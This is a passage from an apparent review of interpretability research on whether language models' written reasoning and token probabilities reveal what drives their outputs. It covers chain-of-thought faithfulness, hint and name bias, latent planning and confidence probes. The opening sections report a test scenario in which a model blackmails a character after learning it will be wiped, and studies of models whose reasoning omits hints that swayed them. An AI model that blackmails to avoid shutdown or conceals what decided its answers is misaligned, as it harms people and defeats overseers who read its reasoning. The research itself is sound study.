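The threat of being wiped may still have influenced the model. Resampling removed the sentences about survival but left the emails that announced the wipe, and a model could act on those without writing about its survival. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and say it doesn't settle whether self-preservation occurs inside the model. Testing the threat's influence would require removing it from the emails and seeing whether blackmail became rarer. The experiment does show that a sentence can give a clear motive for a decision and have almost no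 influence on it.

### Replacements the model would write itself

In earlier tests of a model's reasoning, researchers often edited the reasoning by hand. For *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues added mistakes to chains of thought or paraphrased them, then checked whether the predictions changed. Macar and colleagues wanted to know whether a model treats a sentence it didn't write as it would treat its own.

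The researchers tried to discourage both blackmail and the reporting of Kyle's affair by adding sentences that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some by hand and took others from another model or from the same model in a different context. For comparison, they had the model write many candidates for the same position and kept those with the intended meaning. The sentences written by hand or taken from elsewhere mostly had little effect on the outcome. Those the model wrote for that position had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail.

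The text right after the insertion showed a smaller contrast. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 11% of its own sentences and 25% to 28% of the others, continuing as if nothing had been added. It changed its plan after 67% of its own sentences and 62% to 65% of the others. On mathematics problems, the model ignored its own sentences more often (32%) than handwritten ones (9%). Whether the model's own sentences have more effect may therefore depend on the task.

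Some of that advantage may come from better content. After speculating that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, the model expressed doubt by writing "However, that's speculative." A handwritten alternative was "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The model's sentence is about the passcode idea in particular, while the handwritten one could follow any claim and is easier to pass over.

Macar and colleagues also let an AI agent write insertions using log-probabilities, but these still worked less well than the model's own sentences. The problem is smaller for single tokens, because a tester can pick a natural replacement from a panel of alternatives. The probabilities on a path are useful for this, even though they don't show what the replacement will do.

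### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

Models often omit from their reasoning something that affected the answer. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a report on work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, covers 30 models that answered multiple-choice questions with hints in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. All of them sometimes followed wrong hints. They were more likely to acknowledge a hint they had followed when it was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them, though OpenAI releases only a summary of their reasoning, which may leave out some mentions. The measured rates also depend on which model checks the transcripts, since Claude 3 Opus found far fewer acknowledgements than Claude Opus 4.8 in the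 same set.

Models also leave influences out of their reasoning when no hints are planted. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. At least one of those arguments must leave out what decided the answer.

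Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because no short text can include everything that affected an answer. Many chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, and models mentioned hints much more often when they had a larger token budget. The distinction is fair, so the rest of the reasoning may still be worth reading. But readers can't learn whether the professor's opinion mattered from a chain that omits it, whether the chain is incomplete or unfaithful.

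Macar and colleagues studied how a hint influences a model's answer when the chain of thought doesn't mention it. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B each exam question 100 times with a hint, in which a professor endorsed a wrong option, and 100 times without it. They picked 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose that option more often, by at least ten percentage points. For each of these, they chose a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint.

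They then copied the first sentence of this chain into a prompt without the hint, sampled 100 continuations from the model, and counted how many gave the hinted answer. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. Since the hint was no longer in the prompt, any remaining influence had to come through the copied text.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the researchers copied more sentences, without a jump at any single sentence comparable to the fork at "Mia". In an example from *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning*, a blog post about the same research, the first eight of 30 sentences might raise the share from 10% to 30%.

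The rising curves alone don't prove that the hint caused the rise. If an unhinted chain reached the same wrong answer by chance, copying more of it would also make continuations more likely to reach that answer. Comparing the hinted and unhinted chains as groups gives stronger evidence. The word "Wait", which often comes before a model reconsiders, was 30% rarer in the hinted chains. The hint seems to have made the model less likely to question steps that favoured the professor's answer.

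In the blog post, Paul B, Macar and colleagues suspect that a hint typically raises a token's probability from about 10% to 15%, though they haven't tested this systematically. Such small changes can add up. Suppose the reasoning has 20 points where the model might argue for option B, and the model chooses B if it makes at least five of those arguments. If the probability of an argument at each point is 10%, it chooses B about 4% of the time, and if the probability is 15%, it chooses B about 17% of the time. Yet the average number of arguments for B only rises from two to three, which would be hard to notice in a single reply.

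Reading the text more closely doesn't help much either. When the researchers informally asked other models to find the flaw in hinted reasoning, weaker models found none. Even leading models often agreed with the reasoning, although they could easily answer the question on its own. A classifier that counted words could tell hinted from unhinted chains of reasoning with 65% to 75% accuracy, compared with presumably about 50% for guessing.

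These figures come from one model and from questions where the hint changed the answer, which most hints fail to do. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a small independent project, applied the same procedure to two smaller models and reports the same effect.

### A name on a résumé

Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern with an influence that nobody had planted as a hint. Qwen3-8B read a résumé for a mid-level IT job and decided whether to interview the candidate. The versions of each résumé differed only in the name, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. The researchers chose eight résumés on which the model's decision varied, generated 500 chains of thought for each version, and resampled once from every sentence. They then grouped sentences with similar meanings and calculated how much each group changed the chance of an interview.

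The influential sentences were ordinary. For one résumé, a remark that the candidate was bilingual lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance by up to 7.5 points. Sentences that helped the candidate tended to be slightly more common in reasoning about Black women than in reasoning about White men (a correlation of 0.25).

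A separate regression attributed an average of 77.5% of the name's effect to which sentences appeared. That figure probably overstates how much the sentences caused, because the regression doesn't separate sentences that influence the answer from sentences that only state it. For example, "Therefore, the answer is no" predicts a rejection almost perfectly, but the earlier reasoning has already determined the answer by then, and resampling showed that the sentence itself has a tiny effect.

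None of these chains would look biased to a reader. A recruiter who read in one that a candidate was too senior could check the résumé and find the concern reasonable. The concern appears more often for one name than the other, so the bias is visible only across many replies.

### The same text under two prompts

A path from a hinted prompt might give "Wait" a probability of 0.07 at the start of a sentence. That number looks normal. It becomes informative when the same model, given the same question and the same reasoning without the hint, assigns "Wait" 0.10. With an open-weight model this comparison is cheap, because it requires only running the finished text through the model twice. It also involves no sampling noise, since both runs read exactly the same words. Adding up the differences in log-probability along the text $w$ gives

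$$\log \frac{P(w \mid x, h)}{P(w \mid x)} = \sum_t \log \frac{P(w_t \mid x, h, w_{<t})}{P(w_t \mid x, w_{<t})}$$

where $x$ is the question and $h$ is the hint. If the hint raises ten tokens in a passage from 0.10 to 0.15 and leaves the others alone, the passage is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, times as likely with the hint. No single token would look unusual in either run.

This sum measures the hint's influence on the wording, and some of that influence may not affect the answer. Paul B and colleagues report that the sentences that most raised the share of hinted answers also tended to be those whose token scores the hint had changed most. Measuring the effect on the answer requires sampling complete replies with and without the hint and comparing the distributions of final answers, as Macar and colleagues did when they chose their 40 questions.

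Both comparisons require someone to already suspect a particular influence. Names on résumés and a professor's opinion are obvious things to test. But in a prompt of several thousand words, the influence could be a phrase that nobody thinks to remove, and a probability of 0.07 for "Wait" doesn't identify that phrase.

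## What experiments inside the model show about the causes of token choices

Researchers with access to the network can examine what it has computed by the time it favours a token, alter that, and see whether the token changes. Suppose a model writes "an" and then "accountant". If the network already represented the noun when it wrote the article, then saying that the model chose the article first and then found a noun to fit leaves out part of the cause.

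### Reading and changing internal states

At each token, a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations or a hidden state, and revises it in each layer. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process it. The model then computes the logits from the final list.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from the numbers a model computes internally, such as a word the model will write later. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in those numbers, but the model may not use it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) imagine a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, though the task takes no planning. A probe can also get its answer indirectly. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) notes that a probe trained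 to identify the option a model rejected may just recognise the chosen option and rule it out.

Researchers test whether the model uses the information by changing its activations and observing the output. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy the activations at one token from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. If its output now resembles the second run's, something in the copied activations caused the change. In steering, they add a fixed list of numbers to the activations, usually the average difference between the activations for two kinds of prompt.

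Hanna and Ameisen show how much evidence from probes can differ from evidence from interventions. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduces an animal. A probe on Llama 3 8B's activations at the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the other prompt's animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change. The models still had access to the original first sentence, and presumably worked out a suitable animal from it when they reached that point in the second sentence.

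Patching a whole hidden state doesn't show which part of it matters. Single activations tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a substitute for an MLP, called a transcoder. The transcoder's units, called features, are mostly at zero, and each ideally responds to one concept. People label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. A feature circuit is a map of how features activate one another and lead to a token. The map describes the substitute and can miss much of what the real model does, so the most convincing evidence comes from changing the features in the real model and observing its output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, estimate that their maps gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

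### "An" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen use the term latent planning only when a model's internal representation of a later word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the text before it to fit. The second condition rules out many simple cases. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin didn't shape the text before "Austin".

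The choice between "a" and "an" can depend on a later word. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", each after one completed example. In 105 of them, the intended noun needs "an". All the models usually wrote "a" where it was right. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, wrote "a" every time. The 4B and 8B models did progressively better on the descriptions that needed "an", and the 14B model got more than 80% of them right.

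In the 14B model's circuit for the sentence about financial records, features for "accountant" are active at the word "is", before the model has written the article or the noun. They activate features for saying "an", which raise the logit of "an". The model chooses the article at its own step, using a representation of the word that comes after it.

An ideal predictor of text would have to do something similar, because a token's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the continuations that could follow it. If people would write "an accountant" 70% of the time in this sentence and "a bookkeeper" 30% of the time, "an" should get a probability of 0.7, and a model can't reliably get such numbers right without taking the nouns into account.

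To test the circuits, Hanna and Ameisen switched off the noun's features where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. When the right article was "an", switching the features off made the model less likely to write it, and boosting them made it much more likely. Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism. When the right article was "a", neither change had much effect. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help in either case.

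The difference makes sense if the model writes "a" by default and "an" only when something causes it to. Two paths that look alike can then have different causes. The noun helped produce the article in "an accountant", but in "a bookkeeper" the model would probably have written "a" even without the noun's influence.

The "accountant" features must affect the choice of "an" largely through other features, such as those for saying "an". When Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun's features while holding all other features fixed, the effects were much weaker, and boosting the noun's features hurt as often as it helped. This counts against the simpler explanation that the noun's features raise the logit of "an" directly because the two words often occur together. Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, which would hardly count as planning. Hanna and Ameisen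 reply that models also plan in sentences such as "there is 1 dog", where "is 1 dog" is much less likely to be a single unit.

The article also affects the noun. When the researchers forced the wrong article, even the best models wrote the intended noun only 30% to 40% of the time. After the right article, models larger than 4B parameters wrote it more than 80% of the time. Resampling from the article would show that it changes what follows, but not that the intended noun had helped cause the article.

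Models seem to develop this kind of planning one task at a time. With "is" and "are", the 8B and 14B models were always right, while smaller ones wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog" even though they had the number right. A feature for the number 1, the counterpart of the noun in this task, affected the verb only where it should be "is". With the Spanish articles "el" and "la", no model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it. Few of the expected features were active, and changing them had little effect.

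### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

An article comes just one token before its noun, but Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, planning across a whole line of verse. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it answered, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

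When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model instead wrote a second line about hunger being "a powerful habit", without the "like" that had appeared in the middle of the original line. In the original, the "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, which promoted "like". The experiment shows that the animal helped lead the model to the simile, even though "like" comes several tokens before "rabbit". From the path alone, a reader might conclude only that the simile led the model to the animal.

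The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, steering towards "green" worked only at the line break. These injections show how the model uses a planned word it has been given, but they don't measure how often it plans on its own. The researchers found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the word.

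Planning is less clear in open-weight models. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same first line to Gemma 2 2B, which replied, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no feature that represented "habit" early and also changed the words before it. The features that favoured "habit" took effect only at the last word, where the sounds of the first line and the theme of compulsion combined to produce it.

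The same small model did plan in some of its code. In a program that sorts pairs by their second element, it wrote a comma instead of closing the bracket because features for a "1" that appears several tokens later were already active. (The "1" tells the program to use the second element, since Python counts from 0.) When the researchers suppressed those features, the model closed the bracket and left out the sorting rule. Elsewhere it improvised, sometimes on the next token.

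Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models mostly don't plan their couplets in advance. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line end cause the model to retrieve the rhyme from the first line. When they suppressed the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line and boosted another rhyme's features there, the 8B and 14B models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without this intervention, the 14B model rhymed only about 60% of the time.

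Steering the rhyme features also changed the words before the rhyme, but those words did not lead up to it. With the steering kept on, the models were as likely to finish with the new rhyme after their original line as after the line they had written under steering. Some circuits in the larger models did have features for a particular word shortly before it appeared, such as "night" before "in the night". Models may therefore become able to plan a short phrase before they can plan a whole line.

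Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, interpret similar experiments very differently. They tested 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and call implicit planning universal. Steering at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Steering at a question mark changed the noun in the answer and whether "a" or "an" came before it.

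They also tested whether a second line prepares for its rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in that word. In every model, the word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. This test isolates the words of the second line better than Hanna and Ameisen's, in which the model could still see the first line. But two lines about the same subject may favour the same rhyme words without any plan.

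### Whether the line break carries the rhyme

Researchers disagree partly because they intervene at different points in the text. Maar and colleagues steered at the last word of the first line or at the line break, and kept whichever worked better. Steering at the last word is a bit like editing the prompt so that the line ends differently. A model that uses that word only when generating the rhyme will produce the new rhyme even if it had planned nothing.

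Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the two places separately by activation patching. In one pair of prompts, the first line ends in "fright" in one and "fear" in the other. They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear", for example by ending in "appear". The table shows how often this worked when they patched every layer at one token.

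| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma 3 27B relied causally on the line break. When Ma and Rui patched the line break one layer at a time, the rate peaked at 63% in layer 33 (95% interval, 48% to 78%). Patching the last word worked in the early layers but lost its effect around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. The model seems to copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break at that depth and use the copy in later layers. Five attention heads do most of the copying. When they patched only what those heads carried from the last word to the line break, the rate was 57%.

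In the largest Qwen3 and Llama models too, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the line break much better than from the first word of the second line. But replacing the information at the line break made almost no difference, so probes alone would have given the wrong impression.

The patching study used five pairs of prompts and one task, so the figure of 0.63 is rough, but the gap between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is far too large to be noise. A version with steering and many more prompts showed the same gap. But Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme at the end of the line, not whether the rhyme stored at the line break shaped the words leading up to it. The result therefore meets the first condition for latent planning but doesn't establish the second. A model that doesn't use the line break could also still form a plan somewhere else, such as halfway through the line.

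Reading a path as a series of separate choices is therefore wrong for "an" and "is" in the larger Qwen3 models, for the lines Claude 3.5 Haiku planned, and for some of the code by Gemma 2 2B. It is more accurate for Gemma 2 2B's couplet and for most of Qwen3's couplets, where the model finds its rhyme late. The probabilities don't show which case applies. Planning increased with size in Qwen3, so larger models may plan more, but Llama 3.1 70B made no use of the line break despite having many more parameters than Gemma 3 27B, which did.

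### Hidden states that predict the final answer

The answer to a reasoning problem may be hundreds of tokens away, rather than the few tokens that separate a model from a planned word. Zur and colleagues tested whether the hidden states along a chain of thought already contain information about its final answer. They used Forking Paths Analysis to measure the outcome distribution at each token of Llama 3.2 3B's replies, then trained linear probes to predict that distribution from the hidden state at the same token.

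The text alone might be enough to predict the answer, so the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the hidden states of another model, Gemma 2 2B, as it read Llama's text. The prediction error (Kullback–Leibler divergence) was 0.11 with Llama's own states and 0.19 with Gemma's. Always assigning all the probability to the most common answer gave an error of 0.85. Most of the predictable information was therefore available to any capable reader of the text, and Llama's own states added a smaller amount.

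That extra amount may show that Llama's states carry information about its own later choices, as Zur and colleagues suggest, but Llama is also the larger model and may simply represent the problem better. Zur and colleagues used only ten questions and tested the probes on held-out tokens rather than new questions. Neighbouring tokens tend to have nearly the same outcome distribution, which makes prediction easier for both models.

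They also tried to steer the model towards a chosen answer. In one problem, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model must find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25, so the right answer is a 3% profit. The model worked out the cost correctly, then wrote that it would calculate the "loss", and ended with a 3% loss. Steering towards the right answer worked fairly often before the word "loss" but almost never after it. The outcome distribution also moved away from the right answer at that token.

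Across the tokens of this one reply, the success of steering towards the right answer correlated at 0.57 with the probability that the model would have reached that answer without steering (both on logarithmic scales). Zur and colleagues conclude that a model is easiest to steer while it is uncertain. The results fit that conclusion, but they compare steering only with the probability of one answer, which can be low because the model strongly favours another. Once "loss" is in the text, steering also has to counteract the effect of that word, which stays in the model's input. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a written token can commit the model to an answer than that uncertainty in general makes steering easier.

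### Answers that are settled before the reasoning ends

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. The first was a probe that combines the activations of all the tokens so far. Probes that read a single token did little better than chance. The second was to cut off the reasoning and make the model answer. The third was to have another language model read the text so far and report which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

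On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the text showed an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers compared how fast the probe's and the text reader's accuracy rose, using a measure that is zero when the rates are equal. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged somewhat behind its activations even on hard questions.

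One MMLU question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave the model's final answer a probability of over 90% before the model had written any reasoning. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same. In another reply, about what a line of Python 3 code would print, the probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, with its confidence rising to 90%. At the 38th step, the model pointed out the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe switched to another answer.

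Boppana and colleagues call reasoning like the first example performative. The evidence suggests that much of it made no difference, since stopping DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence would have saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. But "performative" suggests a pretence, and the same pattern would appear if the model made a good first guess, checked it, and found nothing wrong. The Python example shows that such a check can overturn a confident guess. When a probe gives an answer 90%, it predicts that the model will usually end up with that answer, and the remaining reasoning can still matter in the other 10% of cases.

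The model reconsidered or backtracked in 4.5% of steps in replies where the probe's confidence was lower, compared with 2.0% in replies where it was at least 90% throughout. This suggests that such moments often reflect real uncertainty. But changes in the text and changes in the probe's prediction came in no consistent order, so a "wait" in the text doesn't reliably mark when the prediction changed.

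Models can solve some problems only by writing out the steps. Xu, Yu and colleagues (*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, 2026) asked models whether a certain digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a list. Without written reasoning, the models did little better than chance. With it, they counted one digit at a time, and a probe's accuracy at predicting the final answer stayed near 50% until the last digit, then rose above 90%. One more digit can change even to odd, so an earlier state could have held the answer only if the network had already finished the count. On this task, the written steps come close to showing the calculation as it happens. On easier tasks, Xu and colleagues also found early signs of the answer, which they describe as a rough impression, not a worked-out plan.

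On an easy question, an uncertain token in the reasoning may affect only how the model words its steps towards an answer it would have given anyway. The answer token is nearly always close to certain after a chain of thought, so we can't tell from its probability whether the reasoning made the model certain or the model was already certain before it reasoned.

### Internal confidence and the answer's probability

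The model's hidden state may also contain an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use such an estimate to decide whether to answer. The models first answered factual questions with four options, then saw the same questions with a fifth option to decline.

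GPT-4o declined 57% of the time, and more often on questions where its chosen answer had had a low probability in the first round. Each drop of 0.1 in that probability made it about 12 percentage points more likely to decline. The researchers had rescaled the probabilities with a temperature of 4.1, chosen so that they matched GPT-4o's accuracy on other questions. With only two options, this turns a raw probability of 0.99 into 0.75. The rescaled probabilities predicted the model's decisions better than the raw ones an interface returns.

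To test for causation, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B because they could change its activations. They subtracted its average activations on low-confidence questions from those on high-confidence questions, then steered the model on 500 new questions by adding or subtracting the difference. Without steering, Gemma declined to answer 28.2% of the time. At the strongest settings, steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The accuracy of the answers it gave fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence setting to 53.7% at the high-confidence setting, as it answered more questions.

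So something in the hidden state strongly controls whether Gemma answers, but it is less clear whether that is confidence in the answer. The researchers had sorted the questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of declining, so the steering could partly act on a tendency to pick option 5, which is to decline. They calculated that 67.1% of the effect came from a shift in probability from declining to answering. A result like this was almost guaranteed, because under greedy decoding the model declines exactly when option 5 has the highest probability.

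The evidence that the answer's probability leaves something out is stronger. In a separate run, Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after controlling for the answer's probability. Stated confidence and the answer's probability correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. In Gemma, a linear probe on the hidden state just before the answer explained 58% of the variation in the answer's probability and 39% of the variation in stated confidence, including a large part that the answer's probability couldn't explain.

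The model computes the answer's probability from that same hidden state, so the 58% reflects the limits of a linear probe. The result for stated confidence is more interesting, because before the model had written an answer or been asked about its confidence, it already held information related to how it would later rate itself. The probability on the path conveyed only part of that information.

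A probe on Gemma's hidden states was no better than the answer's probability at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the hidden states hold more information. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the probe picked out the right one 59% of the time, compared with 62% for the probability.
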